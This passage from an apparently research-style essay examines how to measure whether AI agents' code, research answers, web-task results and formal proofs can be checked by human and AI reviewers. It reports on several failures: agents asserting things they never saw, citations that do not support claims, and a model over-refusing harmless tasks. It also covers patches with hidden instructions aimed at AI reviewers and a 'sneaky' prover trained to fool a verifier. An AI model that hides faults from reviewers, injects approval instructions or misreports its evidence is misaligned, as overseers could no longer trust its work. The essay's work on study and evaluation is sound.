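
His next premise is that having people review agents' code won't work, because they can't keep up and provide no real assurance. There is good evidence that they struggle to keep up, including the survey by Newman and colleagues. He bases the claim about assurance partly on a 2015 paper about code review at Microsoft, written long before coding agents existed. Even if most people now approve agents' code without much thought, they might catch far more problems with smaller patches, better evidence or more time.

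The last premise is that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and Monperrus expects the benefit to shrink as agents catch more of the faults. An AI review is much cheaper, but the benefit of adding a person depends on which faults the AI reviewer misses.

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60 of 100 faulty patches, and people working alone would catch 50. If people also catch half of the 40 that the AI reviewer missed, they will catch another 20. If people tend to miss the same patches as the AI reviewer, they may catch none. A study should therefore report people's catch rate separately for faulty patches that an AI reviewer has missed.

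Monperrus recognises that an AI reviewer may approve a fault without any sign of doubt, and proposes that several independent agents should have to agree before a patch is approved. Results from Shen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this helps. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. At least one of them rejected 34, or 62%. If their mistakes had been independent, the total would have been about 42, or 76%. The mistakes of models from different companies might overlap less, but one can't assume that they are independent.

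He also concedes that nobody has fully solved the problem of patches with hidden instructions telling an AI reviewer to approve them. He would still have people handle major design decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen.

If Monperrus is right, evaluators should measure the reviewability of routine patches with the AI reviewers that will approve them. They should test people on a sample of the cases that agents pass on to people, because people's catch rate could be much higher on ordinary patches than on those cases.

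### Correct code for the wrong problem

Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the open-source database query engine Apache DataFusion, disagrees with the general idea that human review is out of date, though he doesn't mention Monperrus. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026), he says he often sees AI-written code that works as intended but misses the real problem. It may fix something that troubles no user, or treat a symptom and leave the cause in place.

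For example, several contributors submitted patches that each added a special case for a new kind of database query and introduced bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers stopped taking such patches and began work on a design for the general case. A reviewer who checked each patch only against its own request could easily have approved one after another.

Lamb also thinks code quality suffers when maintainers approve a patch just because an agent has approved it. His evidence is one project's experience, with no measurements of quality, and he notes that human contributors make the same mistakes. The project was under unusual pressure, as open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October.

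His argument shows that finding bugs isn't enough, because someone also has to judge whether the change is a good idea for the project. It doesn't show that people are better than agents at finding bugs. Monperrus would still leave people the changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen, so much of the disagreement is about how common these changes are. Giving AI reviewers a project's design documents and past discussions might make such changes rarer. Researchers could test this by taking patches that pass every test but that maintainers rejected as the wrong solution, mixing them with accepted patches, and seeing whether an AI reviewer with those documents could tell the two apart.

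Another of Lamb's examples shows what could go wrong if evaluators used only models to measure reviewability. He asked for revisions to a change of more than 1,200 lines because its behaviour was hard to verify. The merged version had 191 lines, and it was clear what the change did. An AI reviewer that can read 1,200 lines for a few cents has little reason to ask for such revisions, so agents could score well with AI reviewers even if their work were very hard for people to check.

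Lamb thinks evaluators should measure reviewability with people who know the project. They should ask these reviewers separately whether the patch does what was requested and whether it belongs in the project. Hidden tests can provide labels only for the first question, so the maintainers would have to agree on labels for the second.

Most evaluators can't afford to have people review every output. A model could review 1,000 outputs for about $120, while people review a random sample of perhaps 100 under the same conditions. The study would report the model's and the people's results separately and check whether both rank the agents in the same order. If they don't, the study shouldn't use the model's results to describe how reviewable the outputs are for people. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison when they change the reviewing model or the type of task, or when agents start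 training against the AI reviewer.

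## Reviewing research answers, computer tasks and proofs

Agents also write research reports, carry out tasks on websites and prove theorems. Catch rate, over-rejection rate and review time apply to this work too, but the reviewer has different things to check:

| Output | What the reviewer checks | Evidence that makes checking cheap | Fault most easily missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research answer** | Each claim together with its source | The exact passage that supports the claim | A detail that isn't on the cited page, though the page is relevant |
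| **Computer task** | Each condition in the request, such as a price limit | A screenshot showing that the result meets the condition | A plausible answer that the agent never looked up |
| **Machine-checked proof** | The formal statement of the theorem | Definitions that experts have already vetted | A true statement that isn't the theorem people had in mind |

### Research answers

A link tells the reader where to look, but the page may not support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models answer research questions with cited reports, then made three checks on each citation. A program tested whether the link opened. An AI judge decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. Here are five of the models:

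| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Fewer than half of GPT-5.4's citations passed the last check, but a reader who clicked its links and glanced at each page would find little wrong. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant.

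The last check is strict. A claim fails if the judge is uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage must support every uncited sentence before it. A claim that fails may still be true. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports much higher citation accuracy on another benchmark, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. A support rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rules for what counts as support.

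A reviewability study also has to measure how long it takes to confirm a claim. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that this time depends on the evidence available, the claim's novelty and the reader's expertise, and can't be inferred from the output's length. Researchers interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) found it difficult to judge AI summaries that didn't link claims to passages in the sources. Even with a link, the reader may have to search for a paraphrase of the claim.

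Suppose two reports each make 40 claims, 4 of which are unsupported, so both have a support rate of 90%. One quotes the relevant passage beside each claim, so a reader can check a claim in 20 seconds. The other cites long documents without page numbers, so checking a claim takes 4 minutes. In 16 minutes, the reader can check every claim in the first report but only 4 in the second. If they choose those 4 at random, they have a 36% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim.

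Real readers probably check less than this. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references. Reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested checking the citations most critical to a paper themselves and leaving the less important ones to AI. A study can likewise report the support rate and checking time separately for the claims that the report's conclusion depends on. It can also plant errors by changing one figure in a claim without changing its citation.

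### Computer tasks

Some agents operate a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The user usually sees only the final answer. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but it had only reached a page of search results on topics such as "Diabetes Burnout", and the statement never appeared on its screen.

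EVIDENT has 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people listed what an agent must see to justify an answer. For a question about a protection plan, for example, the agent must see the plan's name, price, accident cover and warranty terms, but it may choose any suitable plan and any route through the site. The benchmark's two main scores are:

- **Task success:** the share of runs in which the final answer appears to complete the task.
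- **Grounded success:** the share of runs in which the answer also rests on evidence. The agent must have seen everything on the list, and what it saw must support the answer's main claims.

The published percentages for the English tasks correspond to these counts:

| Agent | Task success | Also saw the required evidence | Grounded success | Grounded share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 61 of 70 (87.14%) | 49 | 39 of 70 (55.71%) | 64% |
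| **Claude** | 56 of 70 (80.00%) | 40 | 25 of 70 (35.71%) | 45% |
| **GPT** | 49 of 70 (70.00%) | 43 | 36 of 70 (51.43%) | 73% |
| **MolmoWeb-8B** | 40 of 70 (57.14%) | 36 | 32 of 70 (45.71%) | 80% |

Gemini led on both scores, but 22 of its 61 successful answers lacked proper support. The agent had not seen the required evidence for 12 of them, and for the other 10 it had seen the evidence but claimed more than it supported. MolmoWeb, a small open model, succeeded least often of the four, but its successful answers were the most likely to have been checked by the agent.

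To score a run, an AI judge first writes down what the screenshots show, then compares the answer and the list of required evidence with those notes. Nam and colleagues found 91.27% agreement between its labels and people's on 126 runs. Agreement was only 58% to 72% when the judge worked directly from the images instead of from notes. Three people also reviewed 27 Gemini runs in which, according to the judge, the agent had succeeded without seeing the evidence. All three agreed that evidence was missing in 25 of them. The list of required evidence seems fairly objective, since two people who independently wrote lists for 50 tasks agreed on 48.

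Grounded success doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors. An agent that correctly remembers a shop's opening hours fails the test, even though the user gets the right answer. But a reviewer would have to visit the site to confirm that answer. To measure how screenshots affect reviewers, a study could give some people only the answer, others all the screenshots, and others one screenshot for each claim. Gemini's successful English runs averaged about 14 steps, so finding the right screenshot could take much of the review time.

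In *EVERYDAY BENCH*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present EverydayBench, a benchmark of 77 everyday tasks, such as recommending a studio to rent. The agent has to cite a page for each factual claim, and an AI judge opens that page during grading to check whether it supports the claim. A program checks the arithmetic. If a page won't open, the judge marks the claim as unverified instead of false.

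The judge agreed reasonably well with people on 90 claims, with a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.81 between two people. Huang and colleagues also planted errors, such as a changed price or a slightly altered name, and the judge detected 90.7% of them.

Checking live pages shows whether an answer is still good when someone wants to use it, but the labels go out of date. When the researchers regraded the same outputs, the average score fell from 69% to 63% after 20 days and 61% after 30. In a study with human reviewers, someone who rejected a studio because its rent had gone up since the grading would seem to have rejected a correct answer. Researchers should save a copy of each page when the agent submits its work, as EVIDENT does with screenshots, and have everyone review that copy.

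Among four high-scoring agents, the most common fault in research answers was a claim that the cited page only partly supported. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, proposed a newsletter referral scheme with rewards ranging from a public thank-you to store credit, but the cited page mentioned only the thank-you. A reviewer who opened the page and saw a referral scheme could easily miss the added rewards.

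Checking citations also won't reveal what an agent left out. When GPT-6.1 Sol was asked for employment figures on software developers, it found that the official category also included software testers, but it didn't mention this in its table or summary. Even if every figure matched its source, a reader would think the figures covered only developers.

### Proofs

A formal proof is checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that this takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer. Lean is a widely used program for checking proofs this way. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a reviewer has little reason to read the individual steps, but still needs to know what they prove.

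Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a formal statement that looks right but is false in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a formal version might state that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

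Nobody could prove that version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. For example, a continuous function on a closed interval has a highest point, meaning a single *x* where the function is at least as high as at every *y*. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes a faulty version of this theorem in which *x* may depend on *y*. That version is trivially true, because one can choose *x* = *y*, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

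When AI models translate statements into formal code, they often produce valid code that is unfaithful to the original. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as valid code, but only 57.7% met the researchers' criterion for faithfulness.

People make these mistakes too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing formal versions of the main results of 50 papers, and reviewed each one in depth, for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. The models could test special cases or try to disprove a statement, and both are good checks for any reviewer to use. *M2F* (2026) still requires a person to approve every statement, because AI reviewers may miss the same mistakes as the models that wrote the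 statements. Since the human reviewers also missed many mistakes, it makes sense to use both human and AI reviewers.

The effort needed to check a statement depends on its definitions. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, contains definitions that experts have already reviewed. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to over ten thousand pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. For a formal proof, the number of lines of unreviewed definitions behind the statement is therefore a better measure of size than total length.

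By that measure, the longest proof of 2026 was one of the easiest to check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The statement was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll had described it in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published a day after the release, certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement.

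The communities also ran several independent proof checkers in case one had a bug. This was a reasonable precaution. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people had found a number of bugs in Lean's checkers earlier in the year, as AI models became good at finding them.

When a written paper comes with Lean code, someone also has to check that the two match. OpenAI published 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, according to Buzzard, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" might assume so. Even when the Lean code proves the right theorem, it may follow a different argument from the paper's, so checking the code doesn't rule out errors in the written argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites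 a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written one.

Alpöge released no written paper. He first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and put the real figure at about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

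Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether people can follow a correct proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), welcomes mathematical truths that AI can confirm, whether or not anyone understands them. The Lean check is enough for someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to use the proof's ideas on another problem needs an argument they can follow. A study should therefore score whether a proof is correct separately from whether people can follow it.

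Better writing may not be enough to make a proof understandable. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and the new ideas only briefly. He adds that a proof can be too polished. In human writing, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers where the difficulty lies, and removing these makes the text easier to read but harder to learn from.

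A study could test for this problem by giving mathematicians a fixed time to read the written proof, then asking them which step is new and where the argument would fail without one of its assumptions. Asking them how clear the proof seems would miss the problem. Experts could agree on the answers beforehand for proofs that people already understand well, but nobody could do this yet for the Riemann proof.

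## Reporting success and reviewability together

A joint report needs four numbers for each agent: task success, catch rate, over-rejection rate and mean minutes per review. Each should have its 95% interval, and the last three also need the reviewer group and the time limit. Here is an invented report on two coding agents that each attempted 100 tasks. The reviewers were Python programmers new to the project, with up to 30 minutes per patch:

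| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Task success** | 80% (71–87%) | 70% (60–78%) |
| **Catch rate** | 60% (39–78%) | 90% (74–97%) |
| **Over-rejection rate** | 10% (5–19%) | 10% (5–19%) |
| **Mean minutes per review** | 20 (18–22) | 10 (9–11) |

The intervals for the catch rates are wide because A produced only 20 faulty patches and B only 30. Those for review time assume standard deviations of 12 and 6 minutes.

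The report should give the mean review time as well as the median, because the slowest reviews also take up the team's time. The choice of average can change the headline result. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the 246 tasks in METR's 2025 experiment on developers using AI and found a slowdown of 19% when averaging the proportional change per task, but 24% when comparing total hours.

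The report should also state what the reviewers knew about each agent's record. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check another model's briefs on company finances, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when told the true error rate. When told the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. People may not react as strongly, but a high success score could plausibly make them less careful too.

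### What the team ends up with

The four numbers determine how much correct and faulty work gets through review:

| Per 100 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct outputs accepted** | 80 × 0.90 = 72 | 70 × 0.90 = 63 |
| **Faulty outputs accepted** | 20 × 0.40 = 8 | 30 × 0.10 = 3 |
| **Faulty share of accepted work** | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | 3 ÷ 66 = 4.5% |
| **Review minutes per correct accepted output** | 2,000 ÷ 72 = 28 | 1,000 ÷ 63 = 16 |

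Agent A gives the team nine more correct patches, but also five more faulty ones and 1,000 more minutes of review. Which agent is better depends on what these are worth. If each correct accepted output is worth *V* minutes of work and each accepted fault costs *L* minutes, the net values are:

- A: 72*V* − 8*L* − 2,000
- B: 63*V* − 3*L* − 1,000

Subtracting one from the other shows that A is better only when:

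9*V* > 5*L* + 1,000

If a correct patch saves an hour, the left side is 540 and B is better even if faults lose no time. If it saves an eight-hour day, A is better as long as an accepted fault loses less than 664 minutes, or about 11 hours.

That threshold is very uncertain because the 5 in the formula, which is the difference between 8 and 3 accepted faults, has a 95% interval from about −2 to 12. The study is too small to establish that A lets more faults through.

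The formula also gives rejected outputs no value, but someone may repair a rejected patch or use it as a starting point. If each rejected output is worth *X* minutes after subtracting the time needed to repair it, the condition becomes 9*V* > 5*L* + 1,000 + 14*X*, because reviewers reject 34 of B's outputs and 20 of A's. With *V* at 480 minutes and *X* at 120, A is better only if the loss from a fault is less than about five and a half hours.

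In the cost model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who detects an error redoes the whole task, so *X* is the value of the finished task minus the time spent redoing it. If a correct output is worth exactly the labour it saves, *X* is zero and the simple formula holds.

### The cost of an undetected fault

A team can also accept an agent's work without reviewing it. This table gives the net value of 100 tasks in hours, with each correct output worth eight hours and rejected outputs worth nothing:

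| Cost of each accepted fault | A, no review | A, reviewed | B, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 hour** | 620 | 535 | 484 |
| **10 hours** | 440 | 463 | 457 |
| **80 hours** | −960 | −97 | 247 |

When a fault would set the team back less than about eight hours, review isn't worth the time, and the team should choose between A and B on task success alone. This might be true of a script that draws one chart for an internal meeting. Between about 8 and 11 hours, reviewing A's work is the best option by a small margin. Above about 11 hours, as with code that handles payments, the team should choose B despite its lower success rate.

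Few teams know exactly how much time a defect loses them, but many can tell whether it is above or below a threshold. Lijo therefore proposes reporting a "break-even defect cost", the time an AI tool saves per task divided by the extra defects it lets through per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more defects per hundred tasks breaks even at 600 minutes per defect.

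The measure gives a much less favourable result for an experiment with management consultants. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% were correct. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were correct. The break-even time is 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes, so the tool was worth using only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less time than that.

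### One score or several

The best argument for a combined score is that readers will rank the agents anyway. If the results table has four columns, many readers will sort by task success and ignore the rest. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most public leaderboards already rank agents by a single outcome score. A combined score would at least give developers a reason to improve reviewability.

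The difficulty is choosing the weights, because the data don't determine them. A simple average of task success and catch rate gives A 70 points and B 80, but A scores higher if task success gets more than three-quarters of the weight.

An average also doesn't account for how many faults there are to catch. An agent with 99% task success and a 60% catch rate would average 79.5 and rank just below B. Yet reviewers would miss less than one fault per hundred tasks, compared with three for B, and the agent would complete far more tasks correctly.

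Combined scores can also hide weaknesses. In an illustrative test from *AgentAtlas* (2026), no model came first on every measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest control score, 0.95, but scored only 0.28 on a measure of usefulness because it refused too many harmless tasks.

Guo, Hao and colleagues propose a score that multiplies a task's value by success and process quality, then divides by penalties for cost, delay and risk. Each organisation sets the strength of the penalties, and the researchers say the score is not meant as a universal leaderboard score. They also suggest replacing the risk penalty with a fixed limit in safety-critical settings. With a penalty alone, an agent could make up for a few disastrous faults by completing enough routine tasks.

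*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) avoids weights by listing accuracy beside cost and marking the agents with the best accuracy for their cost. The same approach would work with correct outputs accepted, faulty outputs accepted and total review time. If a third agent gave the team 58 correct patches and 7 faulty ones after 1,500 minutes of review, everyone could rule it out, because B is better on all three. Choosing between A and B would still require a judgement about *V* and *L*.

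A benchmark should therefore publish the separate results first. If it adds a single score, net value is better than an average because a team can estimate its weights. The benchmark should show the ranking for at least one low and one high value of *L*, and let readers enter their own.

### How GDPval counted review time

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, with tasks such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI reported that leading models could do this work "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. It added that these figures excluded human oversight and the work of revising and using the output.

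The estimates by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, do include review. On the 220 tasks they released publicly, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. In their simplest scenario, the expert tries the model once, reviews the output and redoes the task if the output isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

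Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the expert's time without AI, and *w* the share of outputs that graders preferred to an expert's work. For GPT-5, this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert is 1.12 times as fast as when working alone.

| Model | Share preferred to expert's work | Speed-up without review | With review, one try | With review, repeated tries |
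|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| **o4-mini** | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| **o3** | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| **GPT-5** | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Including review time reverses the models' speed ranking. GPT-4o works fastest, but using it would slow an expert down, because they would spend nearly two hours reviewing its work and then have to redo most of it.

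These models are now old, but the formula still shows how much review time matters. Halving GPT-5's review time would save experts as much time as raising the share of preferred outputs from 39% to about 52%. Even a model that worked instantly and never failed would make an expert only 3.7 times as fast if each review still took 109 minutes.

The review time is approximated by the average time graders took the first time they judged a task, but they were ranking two or more pieces of work, not deciding whether to accept one. The assumption that experts redo every failed output from scratch is probably too pessimistic. Lijo calculates that GPT-5's speed-up could be from 1.12 to 3.56, depending on how much work the failures need.

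The formula also assumes perfect review, which is a more serious problem for measuring reviewability. If experts caught only 75% of GPT-5's unsatisfactory outputs, they would redo fewer tasks and the speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.35, even though about 15% of all outputs would be unsatisfactory work that nobody had noticed. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, though experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

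### Later benchmarks

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) later used the same 220 tasks and treats review in two ways. Its estimate of the time an AI system saves by working alone leaves out review time, because it subtracts only the system's running time from the expert's time. The paper also uses records of experts working with AI, which include the time spent on prompting, review and correction. Those experts spent about 23% less time on average, making them about 1.3 times as fast.

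*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) lists agents' running times beside estimates of how long auditors need for the same work. Agents took a median of 12 minutes on accounts receivable documents that take a person an estimated 6 to 10 hours, but only about 4% of their attempts fully passed. The running times don't include the time a person would need to check and correct the documents. In a separate test where AI models reviewed and corrected completed documents, every model raised the average scores, though some documents got worse.

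*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) includes human review in its main result. The researchers gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a clinic accepted the confident answers and sent the rest to a person.

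They used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. To qualify, a system and its reviewers together needed an accuracy of at least 76%, measured at the lower end of the confidence interval. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right.

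However, nobody reviewed those cases. Chatrath and colleagues assume that people resolve 90% of them correctly, whichever system wrote the answer. Their benchmark therefore measures how many outputs need review, but not how easy those outputs are to review. Measuring reviewers' success rate for each system would capture this, and the formula could use that rate in place of the assumed 90%.

### A minimum specification

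Researchers could build a benchmark now that measures both properties for two coding agents:

| Component | Minimum |
|---|---|
| **Tasks** | 200 recent tasks from three open-source projects, each with a clear request, a human-written patch and strong hidden tests. Both agents attempt all 200. |
| **Faulty twins** | For 100 tasks that both agents solve, researchers plant the same fault in each agent's patch and the human one, and confirm it with a test. They also include 40 real mistakes by each agent. |
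| **Reviewers** | 24 programmers, half of whom know the projects. Nobody reviews the same task twice or learns who wrote a patch. |
| **Time limits** | 5 and 20 minutes, assigned at random. Reviewers give a verdict, name any fault and may finish early. |
| **Baseline** | The human-written patches, with and without the planted fault, under the same conditions. |
| **Published data** | Every patch, label, verdict, named fault and review time, plus the reviewers' experience and instructions. |

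If the agents succeed on 80% and 70% of the 200 tasks, as in the example, they should have at least 112 solved tasks in common, unless they tend to succeed on different tasks. Each agent would also make at least 40 real mistakes. Calculating accepted faults requires the catch rate for these mistakes, not just for planted errors.

Each of the 100 tasks has six versions: a correct and a faulty patch from each of the three sources. Reviewing each version once under each time limit takes at most 250 hours. Reviewing the 80 real mistakes for up to 20 minutes each adds 27 hours. The total is at most 277 hours, or about 12 hours per reviewer. By comparison, maintainers spent more than 6,000 hours writing the first 150 tasks for Cognition's FrontierCode.

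With 100 planted faults per agent under each time limit, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 60% and 78%. The intervals should allow for differences between reviewers. In a simulation by Lijo with 16 workers, a method that did not account for them produced "95%" intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time.

The researchers should decide how they will analyze the data before the first review and publish the data when the round ends. The next round needs new tasks, since developers may have trained their agents on the old ones.

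## Whether training for success makes outputs harder to check

People who worry that training makes AI systems' work harder to check may mean any of three things:

- Success and reviewability conflict by nature, so an agent can gain one only by giving up some of the other.
- Training that rewards only success lets reviewability decline, because nothing in the reward protects it.
- Training that rewards reviewers' approval makes faults harder to see, because a fault that reviewers miss earns as much as a correct answer.

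If success and reviewability naturally conflict, developers would have to decide how much success to give up. If outputs are hard to check because training rewards only success, developers can add a reward for reviewability. The obvious reward is reviewers' approval, but that could make matters worse if it teaches models to hide faults.

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program or judge gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well.

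### Rewarding only correct answers

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school maths problems. In one version of the training, they rewarded it only for reaching the right final answer. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

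The researchers then had 75 people judge solutions produced at the start of training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps. Each person had 45 seconds per solution and had to judge the solution itself, not just the final answer. Everyone saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so their accuracy equals balanced agreement. The researchers excluded four people whose verdicts were no better than guessing. The test produced 15,983 judgements, including those on solutions from another training method, described below.

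People judged the starting model's solutions reliably. As training went on, their accuracy fell noticeably and they took longer to reach a correct verdict. Accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve consistently, which people have most reason to check.

Some of this may be due to limited reading time, since 45 seconds isn't long to read a solution that works through a problem three times. The main results also give only overall accuracy, so they don't show whether people missed more errors or rejected more correct solutions.

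Results are more mixed across a larger set of tasks. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only its answers. To measure how checkable its written reasoning was, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and had a second model predict it twice, once with the question and once without. If the two predictions match, the reasoning is clear enough to follow without the question. After training, the share of matches was lower on 17 of the 40 kinds of puzzle.

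On geometry problems, the model's reasoning came to include slopes and line equations that a reader could check. On problems about rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Yu and colleagues also trained a version that answered without writing any reasoning. This version did about as well as the one that reasoned on the tasks where the reasoning ended up least checkable and had least influence on the answer. The model apparently didn't need the written steps for those tasks, so rewarding correct answers did nothing to keep those steps clear.

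The measure can detect vagueness, but it has a serious gap, because reasoning that leads clearly to a wrong answer scores as well as reasoning that leads clearly to the right one. It therefore can't replace a catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers find.

A reward for correct answers gives full credit even to a solution with a "miracle step", an unjustified jump to the right answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used a rubric to reward the reasoning as well, and the number of such solutions fell from 175 to 50. A reviewer would therefore have sounder arguments to check. However, the solutions also got longer, so there would be more to read, and flaws that did not affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118.

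Rewarding only success can therefore let reviewability fall, but it doesn't always. None of these experiments involved patches, where the effect could be weaker or stronger. Code has to run, which rules out some kinds of nonsense, but it can run without any structure that helps a reviewer.

### A game between a verifier and two provers

Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by training a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. They call the model that writes solutions the prover and the one that checks them the verifier. Checkability has two parts:

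- **Completeness:** the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every solution.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it.

In symbols, let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* gives the right answer to problem *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, from 0 for certain rejection to 1 for certain acceptance. If *h* is the helpful prover and *s* is any prover of the same kind, then for every problem *x*:

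- completeness: *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1
- soundness: if *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0

Completeness requires perfect task success and an over-rejection rate of zero. Soundness requires a catch rate of 100% even against deliberate deception, which is much harder to catch than honest mistakes. No real model fully achieves either, so the researchers aimed for approximate versions.

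The training runs in rounds:

1. Researchers split a set of problems with known answers into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover.
2. They train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
3. They tell the prover, at random, to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful role calls for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do. One model plays both roles.
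4. They train the prover by reinforcement learning while the verifier stays fixed.
5. Once the sneaky solutions score as highly as the helpful ones, they add the new solutions to the verifier's examples. Both models then start the next round from their original state.

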